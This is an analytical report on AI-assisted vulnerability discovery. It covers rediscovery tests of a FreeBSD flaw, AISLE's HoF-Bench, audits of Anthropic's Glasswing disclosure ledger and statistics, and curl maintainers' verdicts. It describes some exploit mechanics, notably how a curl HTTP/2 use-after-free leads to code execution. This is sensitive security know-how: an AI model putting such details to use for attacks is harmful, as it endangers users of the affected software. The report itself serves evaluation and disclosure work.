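In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on all of the about 50 files in the part of the kernel that contains the flaw. He used two open-weight models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the scanner failed to report the flaw with either one. Google's Gemma 4 31B hallucinated a length check that wasn't in the code. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the overflow, but the scanner dropped the finding after three rounds of review rated it uncertain, valid and uncertain.

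Both misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar reran the step that had failed, Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 attempts, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14. A single run of a scanner like this is therefore poor evidence of whether a model can find a flaw.

False alarms remained a problem. Gemma's full run ended with 30 findings marked as valid, but only one was a real defect, an unrelated bug that could make the kernel lock up. clearbluejar then added a step that asked the model to trace each finding back to something an attacker could reach. This cut the 30 findings to five, which still needed checking by hand. The known flaw wasn't among the 30, so he ran it through the new step separately five times, and the step kept it each time. The result is promising, but he designed the step knowing which flaw it had to keep.

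Two companies got nearly opposite results from the same publicly available models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. According to Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, both models found the flaw in three out of three attempts when given the file. According to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), neither model found it correctly in eight attempts at the whole file, and neither did three other models.

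The setup probably explains most of the difference. Vidoc had the model divide the file into 42 chunks and sent a separate agent to each, whereas Semgrep used one simple prompt for the whole file. Semgrep's scoring was also questionable. It gave full marks only to answers that mentioned a particular size limit or the exact length of the overflow, and partial marks to answers describing an alignment "bypass" that doesn't appear in FreeBSD's account. When Semgrep supplied only the function, both models flagged it and identified the nature of the bug every time. Semgrep's headline result is therefore weak evidence that public models can't find this flaw. It fits fairly well with Fort's view that the setup around the model matters a great deal.

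| Test | What the model received | Attempts | Found the flaw | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, isolated function | The function and a note on its data | 8 models, once each | 8 of 8 | 13 of 19 runs on fixed code | Total not given |
| Fort, nano-analyzer | The whole file | 6 models, 3 times each | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 runs on fixed code | Under $100, including two kernel scans |
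| clearbluejar | About 50 files | 2 models, once each | 0 of 2, but usually on reruns of the failed step | 29 of 30 findings (Gemma) | About $12 |
| Vidoc Security | The file, in chunks | 2 models, 3 times each | 6 of 6 | Not given | Under $30 per file |
| Semgrep | The whole file | 5 models, 8 times each | 2 of 40 as the main finding, 8 as a secondary one | Not given | Not given |

### HoF-Bench: rediscovering 95 of AISLE's own finds

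In July, AISLE tried rediscovery on a larger scale. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) used 95 CVEs that AISLE's systems had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl but not FreeBSD. For each CVE, a simple scanner received the code from before the fix and a list of one to seven files to examine, always including the vulnerable one. It did not receive the CVE number, the description or the fix.

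Ten small or inexpensive models each went through all 95 cases eight times, four with a generated briefing and four without. The best, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 (68%) over four passes. A single pass typically found about two thirds of the flaws a model found in four, so that figure depends a lot on repetition. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript projects but only 31% of those in C. FreeBSD's kernel is written in C, as are many of Anthropic's other showcase targets, so the 68% probably overstates how well small models find flaws in that kind of software.

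A larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, judged each finding by comparing it with the true description of the flaw, without being shown which scanner model had produced it. To count as a rediscovery, a finding had to identify the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact. Identifying only the right file or type of weakness wasn't enough. Nobody checked the verdicts by hand, and GPT-5.6 terra comes from the same company as several of the models it judged.

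The benchmark can't measure false alarms because every case in it contains a known vulnerability. Simecek and colleagues instead report that models produced three or four distinct findings for each CVE they rediscovered. The others may be false alarms or real flaws that nobody has confirmed.

All of the authors worked for AISLE or had ties to it, and the company benefits if people believe that a good system matters more than access to the most powerful model. They disclose this and published the data and raw outputs so that others can check their choices. But even if every verdict is right, the benchmark shows only that cheap models can find many of the flaws that AISLE's system found. It wasn't built from the flaws that matter most for Anthropic's claim, which are those that only Mythos could find.

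### Whether rediscovery refutes the capability claim

Vidoc concluded from its results that the capabilities Anthropic had pointed to were already available in public models. Fort was more careful, accepting that Mythos was almost certainly very capable but disputing the suggestion that finding such flaws required a restricted model.

Critics replied that the testers had given the models too much help. Semgrep's *Mythos* compared the tests to the aftermath of Heartbleed, a famous flaw in OpenSSL, when many vendors rushed to show that their tools could find it. Finding a well-known flaw means little without the false positive rate and evidence that the method works on other flaws.

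AISLE has a reasonable answer to the objection about hints, because Anthropic's own setup ranked the files by how likely they were to contain bugs and assigned each copy of the model a different file. Giving a small model the right file is therefore closer to Anthropic's conditions than it first appears, but giving it the right function and a note about the attacker's input provides more help than Anthropic's setup did. Mythos could also run the code to test suspected bugs, which would have helped it discard false positives.

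Rerunning old flaws doesn't easily avoid the problem of known answers, because testers can keep adjusting their prompts until the right answer appears. AISLE's better reply is its new discoveries. Fort later wrote that AISLE could go into a codebase after Mythos and find flaws that Mythos had missed, including in FreeBSD, and that these had received CVE numbers. AISLE compared the two records using only public advisories and CVE credits, and acknowledged that both companies might have other findings still under embargo. The discoveries are good evidence that AISLE's system works, but much weaker evidence about small models, because AISLE has used a range of models in that work, including Anthropic's.

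Training data could also have given the models an advantage. Simecek and colleagues can't rule this out for HoF-Bench, since all 95 CVEs were already public. For the FreeBSD flaw, the small open-weight models are unlikely to have memorised the answer. OpenAI released the GPT-OSS models in August 2025, seven months before the advisory.

Their training data may have included a very similar flaw, though. VulDB's *MIT Kerberos up to 5-1.6.2 lib/rpc/svc_auth_gss.c RPCSEC_GSS memory corruption* describes an overflow in a function with almost the same name and purpose as the FreeBSD one. That flaw became public in September 2007, more than a year before the FreeBSD bug entered the code. Nobody has shown that it helped any model, but if it did, it could have helped Mythos as well. Carlini and colleagues had argued that a model can't find a zero-day by remembering it from the training data. This is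 true of the exact flaw, but the model could still remember a similar one.

The programmer who blogs as antirez raised a deeper objection, using the OpenBSD flaw as his example. He tried GPT-OSS-120b on it and concluded that weak models report suspicious patterns without understanding how they combine into a crash. Somewhat stronger models make fewer things up, so they are less likely to report anything. His argument fits how most of Fort's models treated the fixed FreeBSD code, but it is less convincing for nano-analyzer, which mostly did not flag the fixed version. An attacker may not care whether the model understood the flaw, as long as the list of suspected flaws is short enough to check. The FreeBSD flaw is also much simpler, so pattern matching may be enough to find it.

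Understanding matters more for building an exploit, which none of the rediscovery tests attempted. That is a big gap, because exploit building had worried Cheng and colleagues most. Fort asked his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and fit a long attack into a small space. They offered plausible ideas that nobody tested, and none arrived at the approach Fort credited to Mythos, which split the attack over 15 messages. He suggested that models like Mythos had an advantage in this kind of step.

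But Fort seems to have mixed up two exploits. The one with 15 messages was Calif's, while Anthropic's used six. A model already on general release, with a person guiding it, had therefore managed the step that Fort thought might need Mythos. For this flaw, the remaining difference between Mythos and its predecessor is the amount of human help. Calif used 44 prompts with the earlier model, while Anthropic says it gave Mythos a single request.

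So the sceptics' inference is too strong. The tests show that a model given the right file didn't have to be Mythos to find this flaw, but they don't show that a small model could have found it among hundreds of files and then written the exploit by itself.

### What a conclusive test would need

FreeBSD's fix and Calif's exploit prove that the flaw is real and exploitable, and FreeBSD's developers treated it as serious. The flaw is old and has no known earlier report, so it was very likely previously unknown. More reproductions would add little evidence on any of these points. They also wouldn't help verify the claim of thousands of flaws, because this is one example that Anthropic chose.

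To check that Mythos worked alone, an outsider would need Anthropic's logs, including the exact model version, every prompt, and every FreeBSD run. Without the runs that found nothing, the outsider couldn't tell one lucky success from a dependable ability. Anthropic could show the logs to an auditor in confidence if they contained details of unfixed flaws.

Comparing Mythos with other models requires access to all of them. Each model should get the same code, tools and budget, and the testers should fix the number of runs in advance. The code should contain flaws that aren't public or that the testers planted. People who don't know which model produced which finding should check every finding, including the wrong ones. An exploit should count only if it works on a normally configured machine and any human help is recorded.

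Access to Mythos's results isn't enough for a fair comparison with other models. Semgrep's later test, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, did include Mythos's results, on flaws that let one user open another user's data. Mythos ranked 15th out of 17 setups by the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model beat it for $4.29 a run. But a language model judged Mythos's answers, while a fixed matching rule judged the others. Mythos was also looking for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep had no breakdown of what the Mythos scan cost.

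## Anthropic's disclosure ledger and VulnCheck's audit of it

VulnCheck, a security company that sells data about vulnerabilities, searched the CVE list and found that in mid-April the FreeBSD flaw was still the only one with a CVE number that outsiders could tie explicitly to Project Glasswing. Anthropic has since opened a public ledger of its findings, and VulnCheck has audited it several times. The two companies mostly agree on the numbers but interpret them differently.

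### Searching the CVE list for Anthropic's name

On 15 April, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck published a review of the 75 CVE records that contained the word "Anthropic". Thirty-five described flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' integrations with them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them. Firefox accounted for 28 of those, the cryptography library wolfSSL for nine, and FreeBSD, OpenSSL and the web server NGINX for one each. Only the FreeBSD flaw was explicitly linked to Glasswing, and that link appeared in Anthropic's announcement, not in the CVE record.

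This search couldn't test the claim of thousands of flaws. Over 99% of them had no patch in April, and a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day of the announcement could stay secret until early July. An outsider should have expected very few records by mid-April, whether Anthropic had found fifty flaws or five thousand. Garrity mentioned the embargoes and wrote that a full assessment would have to wait, but he also concluded that Glasswing's publicly attributable impact "remains limited so far", which readers could easily misread as evidence against Anthropic's claim.

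The method also depends on the credit field, which CNAs fill in however they like. A Glasswing partner that finds a flaw in its own product has no particular reason to mention Anthropic. Credits can also overstate Anthropic's role. The OpenSSL record names two researchers from AISLE and one from Anthropic, but Garrity later described what seems to be the same flaw as one that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

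### What Anthropic hashes, and what it reveals

Anthropic opened the ledger on 22 May. Each entry starts as a hash commitment, like the fifteen that Carlini and colleagues had published in April. Anthropic writes up the finding as a text file in a strict format, with the fields in a fixed order and no spaces between them, because a single extra space would change the fingerprint. The file includes:

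- the project, the exact version of the code and the location of the flaw
- a description and steps to reproduce it
- the severity ratings from Claude and from the outside security firm, if there was one
- a separate fingerprint of the proof-of-concept file.

Anthropic runs this file through a hash function called SHA-3-512 and publishes the result.

Outsiders then learn about the finding in stages. Until Anthropic has told the maintainer, the ledger shows only the fingerprint and a commitment date. After the report goes out, Anthropic adds its status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure window closes. Anthropic then normally publishes the original file, so anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

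Anthropic says it never removes a fingerprint. If it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the entry stays in the list, crossed out, but outsiders see only the fingerprint and the date, not the project or the reason for the withdrawal. If it withdraws a finding after revealing it, the full page usually stays up, with the date of the withdrawal and sometimes the reason. In some cases, though, Anthropic can cancel the reveal and take down both the report and the original file.

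### A toy commitment

A much simpler hash shows how this works. Suppose a finder discovers a flaw in file 7, at line 412, with severity 3 out of 4, and writes these digits in a row as 74123. The toy hash squares the number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The square is 5,494,219,129, which leaves a remainder of 382, so the finder publishes 382 and keeps 74123 secret. When the finder reveals 74123 months later, anyone with a calculator can recompute 382. If the finder had meanwhile raised the severity to 4, the number would be 74124 and the remainder would be 76, which wouldn't match the published 382.

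This toy hash is too weak for real use because it has fewer than a thousand possible results. A dishonest finder could search for a different record that also gives 382, such as file 8, line 409, severity 3, since 84093 squared leaves the same remainder. SHA-3-512 has about 10^154 possible fingerprints, which makes such a search hopeless.

Even a perfect hash only shows that the text hasn't changed. The fingerprint would still be 382 if line 412 were completely safe, or if a person had found the flaw without a model's help or copied it from somebody else's bug report. Anthropic's files have a field for Claude's severity rating, but Anthropic fills it in.

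Keeping every fingerprint prevents a lab from publishing fingerprints of a thousand guesses, revealing the ten that turned out to be right, and deleting the rest. On Anthropic's ledger, the other 990 would remain as unopened or withdrawn entries. But Anthropic lists only findings that it has reported or plans to report, so candidates that the outside firms rejected need never appear.

### Dates from Anthropic's own records

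A commitment is good evidence of a date only if outsiders know when the fingerprint became public. When the ledger opened, Anthropic wrote that its fingerprints could be used to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". By November, Anthropic had added that the commitment date "comes from our records" and may be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the fingerprint. For example, the FreeBSD entry has a commitment date almost two months earlier than the file it refers to.

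The reveal dates have a similar problem. Anthropic says it revealed the FreeBSD entry on 2 June. But on 9 June, Garrity wrote in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the flaw wasn't on the ledger and that Anthropic hadn't really updated it since its launch. He complained again in September that Anthropic added entries in occasional batches, with reveal dates that didn't match the days the entries appeared.

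Outsiders can get around this by saving copies of the ledger. A copy saved on 2 November proves that Anthropic had committed to every entry in it by then, whatever dates are on the entries. The fifteen fingerprints in the April post are better evidence of timing than most of the ledger because many people saw them that week. Anthropic could easily fix the problem by having an independent timestamping service sign each new batch.

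The dates matter most when a flaw was fixed before Anthropic reported it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 revealed findings of this kind. A published patch shows where the flaw was, so only a trustworthy date could show that Claude found the flaw without the patch. Anthropic may well have found these flaws before anybody else and been slow to report them, which wouldn't be surprising given its backlog.

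### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The ledger is part of a dashboard on which Anthropic counts its findings in open-source software at each stage of disclosure. (It leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products.)

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
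| Reported after that review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Advisories (May) or identifiers (November) | 88 | 733 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produced, so the top row mainly measures how much Anthropic has run its models. In May, Anthropic attributed all of the findings to Mythos Preview, but the November totals include findings from other Claude models without a breakdown, so readers can't tell from them how much Mythos Preview adds to what its predecessors could do.

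Nearly two thirds of the reports that maintainers received had no outside review. In April, Carlini and colleagues had said that contractors checked every report before it went out, and promised to announce any relaxation of this in advance. By late May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports, though it said the maintainers had asked for them. That seems consistent with the promise, or at least with its purpose. But according to the November dashboard, Anthropic also reports findings directly in other circumstances. Between May and November, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which sends machine-written reports straight to projects that sign up. In the announcement, Anthropic described a shortage of people to validate findings as the bottleneck.

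Anthropic counts a report as "acknowledged" once the maintainer has responded to it, even if the response rejects the report. Anthropic doesn't publish a maintainer confirmation rate, meaning the share of its reports that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities. That rate would be the most useful number on the page for anyone checking Anthropic's claims.

Patches are better evidence, as Anthropic says, because maintainers rarely change their code for a flaw they don't believe in. The patch count is probably a little low because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, though Anthropic uses Claude to look for those fixes. The count also lags behind the reports, since a maintainer who received one in October may not have had time to act on it by 2 November.

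The 733 identifiers consist of 230 CVE numbers and 503 GHSAs, and some findings have more than one identifier. Three findings in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, have seven between them. The May figure of 88 counted only patched flaws with an advisory, so it isn't comparable with the November one.

### What a true positive includes

Anthropic's true positive rate is the number of findings that the outside firms judged to be real, divided by the number they reviewed. On 2 November, it was 6,009 out of 6,376, or 94.2%. Real bugs count as true positives even if somebody had already reported them or the maintainer probably won't fix them. Anthropic's reason is that the firms decide before the maintainer has seen the report, so the maintainer's response isn't yet known.

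This is a sensible way to measure whether the model is hallucinating, and 94.2% is an impressive result. It is less useful for estimating how many new vulnerabilities Anthropic has found, because a true positive may be neither new nor important. In *Glasswing*, a recount for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) adds that the firms have reviewed only about 17% of the candidates. The rate also doesn't cover the 3,225 reports that went to maintainers without a review.

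VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that it is odd for the rate to rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while Anthropic was withdrawing hundreds of findings and marking many more as duplicates. Anthropic counts duplicates as valid, which answers part of this objection. VulnCheck also cites curl, whose maintainers rejected more than half of the reports they had assessed by early November. But VulnCheck describes the curl reports as OSS Scanner reports, which the firms don't review, so those rejections wouldn't affect the rate.

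A better reason to question the increase is that the number of unconfirmed findings fell while the firms reviewed more. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings by 26 August and confirmed 4,576, leaving 432 unconfirmed. By 2 November they had reviewed another 1,368, but only 367 of the total were unconfirmed. Even if the firms had confirmed every new finding, the rate would have reached only 93.2%.

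So the firms must have reversed some of their earlier verdicts, or Anthropic removed some unconfirmed findings from the count. Either could be legitimate. For example, a firm might fail to reproduce a flaw and then succeed with better instructions. But in its notes on the November update, Anthropic explains why three other totals fell and doesn't mention this one. The effect is small, and a rate in the low nineties would support the same conclusion about hallucination.

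### How 217 and 629 can both be right

VulnCheck's most quoted number, 15 new fixes, comes from counting the ledger entries marked as fixed. Garrity found 27 in June, 202 in September and 217 in November. VulnCheck concluded in its November audit that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and "fixed just 15 more". But the number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208, from 421 in the September audit to 629 in the November audit.

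Cornelißen checked VulnCheck's individual figures against the dashboard and found them correct, but noticed that the two companies were counting different things. Anthropic counts every reported flaw that it knows has a patch, while VulnCheck counts only those whose ledger entry says "fixed". In September, Garrity could name the projects that the fixed entries belonged to, so those entries seem to be ones that Anthropic had already revealed. Under the policy that applied in 2026, Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so a flaw that a maintainer fixed in October would belong in Anthropic's 629 but not yet in VulnCheck's 217.

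That wait explains only part of the gap. The 45 days should have ended by about 10 October for the 421 flaws that already had patches in the late-August snapshot, but only 217 entries were marked "fixed" on 2 November. Anthropic may have extended the wait for some of the others or later marked some as duplicates, but it also seems slow to update the ledger. VulnCheck is therefore right that the public record is well behind, but wrong that fixes have almost stopped. The 217 figure is more useful to anyone who doesn't want to take Anthropic's word, because outsiders can look up those flaws and read the patches.

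Some of VulnCheck's other comparisons are flawed. It divides the fixed entries by all 37,966 findings, but maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Dividing the 629 patches by the 5,087 reports gives about 12%, which is still low, but more than half of those reports went out after the late-August snapshot, so many maintainers had had less than ten weeks to patch the flaws. VulnCheck also describes all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", although most still show little more than a fingerprint and a severity rating.

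The news article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) mistakenly reported that 5,276 of the entries had been validated as real and unique. That number is the total minus duplicates and withdrawals, and it includes thousands of reports that no outside firm had reviewed.

### Duplicates and withdrawals

On 2 November, the ledger's 7,349 entries had the following statuses, according to VulnCheck's count as Poireault reported it.

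| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

(VulnCheck gives the number of duplicates as both 1,654 and 1,670. The smaller figure makes the statuses add up to the total.)

Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If somebody else had already found the bug, Anthropic would normally withdraw the entry or say so on the finding's page. VulnCheck is therefore wrong to treat the duplicates as evidence for Garrity's reasonable warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. The apparent jump from two duplicates in September also partly reflects a change of labels, since the earlier ledger called those two entries "merged", according to EconoTimes.

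The duplicates do weaken Anthropic's totals in another way. They make up 22.5% of the ledger, so Anthropic had committed to many flaws more than once. VulnCheck's figure of 4.4% understates this because it is a share of all candidates, most of which never reached the ledger. Anthropic has removed the duplicates from its count of reported flaws but doesn't say it has removed them from the 6,009 findings judged valid, so that number may include some flaws more than once.

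Many of the duplicates had probably already reached maintainers. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. By 2 November, the dashboard showed 3,225 direct reports, and the difference is close to the number of entries marked as duplicates. If duplicates explain the drop, maintainers had been doing sorting that Anthropic should have done before sending the reports.

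The 419 withdrawals are harder to interpret. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding or learns that the issue was already known, but also if it edits the write-up, since the edited file has a new fingerprint and needs a new entry. Outsiders can't tell how many withdrawals reflect mistakes rather than edits, because Anthropic doesn't have to give a reason for withdrawing an entry before its reveal.

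### 442 CVE numbers, two of them exploited

VulnCheck has kept its own public list of CVE numbers it can attribute to Anthropic, using CVE records, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and the ledger itself. By 9 November the list had 442, more than the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard. One likely reason for the difference is that VulnCheck looks for credits to Anthropic's researchers anywhere, while the dashboard covers only flaws that Anthropic disclosed through this programme. VulnCheck's list is stronger evidence than the April search because seven months had passed and many embargoes had ended.

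VulnCheck emphasizes that 442 is only about 0.5% of all the CVE numbers published in 2026. Anthropic never claimed to find most of the world's vulnerabilities, however, and 442 in less than a year is a large number for one company's research team. It is still far short of "thousands", and the public record will reach thousands only if maintainers confirm many more of the flaws that are still secret. A few dozen of the 442 probably predate Glasswing, since 30 of the 40 records in the April search came out before the announcement.

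VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws. One of them, CVE-2026-26980, lets a stranger read the database of a website that runs on the Ghost publishing system. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the flaws aren't very useful to attackers and that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

The evidence for this is quite weak. Attackers choose targets for many reasons, and a flaw that the maintainer fixes before anyone else hears of it is supposed to go unexploited. Real attacks also don't show whether Mythos could have exploited the other 440. The two cases show that at least some of the flaws were serious enough for criminals or spies to exploit. VulnCheck used its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities for this check, not the one CISA maintains.

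### How serious the flaws are

Garrity's September audit compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. This seems to contradict the April post, in which contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports. On 2 November the dashboard gave a similar figure, 88.0%, based on 1,868 findings.

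The main difference is that Garrity compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings, while Anthropic compared them with ratings from firms it pays. Anthropic doesn't say whether the firms could see Claude's rating before choosing their own. If they could, some of the agreement may come from anchoring.

But the firms agreed with Claude much less often in the figures Anthropic reported in May. Those figures covered 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The reviewers, almost always the outside firms, judged 1,587 of them to be real but rated only 1,094 high or critical, which is 62.4% of the total, or 69% of the real ones. In the November comparison, Claude had rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms kept 1,373 of them (96%) in that range.

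Selection probably explains most of this. The November comparison includes only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting high- and critical-severity flaws. A finding that a firm downgrades from high to medium is therefore less likely to be reported soon and appear in the comparison. Findings that the firms rejected would also be missing. Claude may also have become better at rating severity, but the May figure of 62.4% is a better guide to how accurate its high ratings are when first checked. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the 198 reports in the April figure.

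Agreement was lower for critical findings than overall. Of the 302 findings in the November comparison that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on 170, or 56%, and lowered most of the rest to high.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a smaller comparison by the supply chain security company Echo. For 27 of Anthropic's early findings that had CVE numbers, Echo compared Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers and independent scorers. Claude had overstated the severity of 13, understated one and matched on the other 13. It had rated eight of the flaws critical, and only one of those ratings held up.

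One of the overstated flaws was in Temporal Server, which companies use to run long automated tasks. Claude rated it critical because one customer of a shared system could interfere with another's tasks. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would need a privileged internal password and could only affect tasks they knew about. MinIO, a storage system, had a flaw that Claude rated critical, an outside firm rated high and the maintainers rated medium. That attack also needed a powerful credential and only let the attacker read data.

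In both cases the maintainers' explanations rely on specific facts that anyone with a copy of the software could check, so their interest in a lower rating matters less. Anthropic accepts that maintainers often apply rules for their own project that Claude can't see, and says the outside firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's because the firms take this context into account. Garrity's complaint that Anthropic doesn't publish the CVSS details behind its ratings also seems fair. Without them, nobody can tell whether Claude misjudged what an attacker could do or what access the attacker would need.

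Maintainers rated 51.3% of the flaws in Garrity's comparison high or critical. Their ratings normally become known through published advisories, so this figure mostly describes flaws they thought were worth announcing, and the share might be lower among all the reports they received. The figure still supports the claim that many of Anthropic's findings are serious, but not the April estimate of how many, which relied on Claude's ratings being nearly always right.

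### Who pays the people doing the checking

Anthropic chooses and pays the six firms behind the true positive rate, so a firm that wants more work has a reason to please it. There is no evidence that this has affected the firms' verdicts, and Anthropic has good reason to want honest ones, since maintainers would quickly notice bad reports and that would embarrass it. But maintainers can only check the findings they receive. Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that the firms judged valid, so the firms' verdicts are the only outside evidence for the other 4,147. Publishing the reports that the firms rejected, once it was safe, would make their judgement easier to assess.

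VulnCheck isn't a neutral auditor either. It sells intelligence about which vulnerabilities matter, and Garrity's posts from April, June and September end with an advertisement for a product that helps customers decide what to fix first. That business benefits from the message that AI companies are producing a huge number of findings that attackers mostly ignore. Cornelißen points this out and adds, reasonably, that it doesn't make VulnCheck's numbers false. He also has a product to promote, a much smaller AI-assisted search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects after checking each one. The best reason to trust either of them is that other people can repeat their counts.

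More of Anthropic's evidence should soon be open to the same kind of checking. In June, Garrity noticed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline and still secret. Anthropic has now given maintainers another 30 days to fix high- and critical-severity flaws that are past the deadline. From 1 January 2027, it will publish its reports on the flaws that remain unfixed, according to *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anyone could then try the reproduction steps, including on flaws whose maintainers never replied.

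## How curl's maintainers judged AI-found vulnerabilities

Anthropic doesn't publish the share of its reports that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities, but anyone can calculate it for curl because Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, published the maintainers' verdicts on two sets of findings from Anthropic's models. The maintainers accepted one of five claimed vulnerabilities in May 2026 and five of 45 in November.

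These rates depend heavily on how curl distinguishes vulnerabilities from other bugs. They look very bad for Anthropic, but most of the findings that curl rejected in November were real bugs.

### Six volunteers and a heavily searched codebase

curl transfers data over the internet, either as a command-line tool or as a library, libcurl, inside other programs. Stenberg (2026) roughly estimates that libcurl runs in thirty billion installations. The security team consists of six maintainers, who also make the project's main decisions and receive no pay for the role, as Stenberg (2026), in *The 2026 curl team*, explains.

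When a report arrives, several members of the team usually study it, try any included code and question the reporter. If they accept the flaw, they agree on a severity with the reporter and write a first patch, which helps them check that they understand the problem (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025). curl is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it assigns CVE numbers for its own code. This gives the team more control than it had in 2023, when an outsider obtained CVE-2020-19909 for a harmless bug.

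curl uses four severity levels and refuses to use CVSS scores. Its policy defines a low-severity flaw as one that is "truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger", for example because it depends on rare options or precise timing. Anything less serious than that is "just a bug".

Flaws in curl's code are hard to find. Developers had been fuzzing it (feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs) for years, and AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before the May scan. Anyone who finds a serious flaw in curl has therefore found something that many earlier searches missed. Because the easy flaws are gone, a good finder may still turn up very little. Many of the remaining flaws are minor and awkward to trigger, so even a good finder should expect curl to reject more of its reports than most projects would.

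### The May scan: five "confirmed", one accepted

Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Weeks passed without access, and someone who already had the model eventually ran a scan for him. He received the report on 6 May. It covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, though no one had yet confirmed them independently of the scan.

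After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one of the five reported vulnerabilities and rated it low severity. Three described limitations already mentioned in curl's documentation, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it didn't call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false alarms among them.

He concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He thought Mythos might be slightly better than earlier tools, but not by enough to matter much. But he also wrote that AI tools find flaws far better than traditional code analysers do, and he accepted that Mythos might do better on other software.

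This scan doesn't compare Mythos fairly with its rivals because, as Stenberg pointed out, the other tools had gone first and found the easier bugs. A fairer comparison would run every tool on a version of curl from before the bugs found by AI tools were fixed. One reader suggested this, but Stenberg left it for others to do.

It was also a single scan by a third party, and Stenberg didn't know how much computation it used. More passes might have found more vulnerabilities, as they did in AISLE's HoF-Bench tests.

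The method may have limited Mythos's results too. According to the scan report, copies of the model read the files in parallel, and the main session then checked each suspected flaw against the source code. In Anthropic's own April searches, the model could also run the program to test suspected flaws. The scan didn't test the model's ability to write exploits, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model.

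The May result is decent evidence that one scan with Mythos doesn't find many serious flaws in well-tested software, but much weaker evidence that Mythos is no better than other tools.

### From an empty list to a high-severity flaw

On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. Within days, curl had accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes the result as "six to zero".

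Fort is right that the comparison has some unusual strengths. Stenberg had published the zero before AISLE started, and curl's maintainers decided which findings counted. But a tool that has already reported what it can find will tend to find nothing new when someone runs it again. The six CVEs show that AISLE's system could find flaws the other two had missed, but the score doesn't show which system would find more from the same starting point.

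On 15 September, within two weeks of Fort's post, Anthropic reported a use-after-free flaw in curl, in which the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg describes the flaw as one of the worst in curl for a long time.

The attack begins when someone uses curl to upload data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. The server stalls the upload and then cancels it. curl releases the memory that held its record of the transfer, but accidentally keeps a pointer to it. As curl shuts down the connection, the server can make it download data into that same memory. curl then treats part of the data as the address of code to run. It also leaks information about its memory layout, which helps the attacker get past a standard defence.

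The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Before this one, curl had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). A successful attack needs an upload of roughly the right size and a pattern of memory use that varies between systems, so the team didn't rate the flaw critical. Stenberg thinks a crash is much more likely than a takeover.

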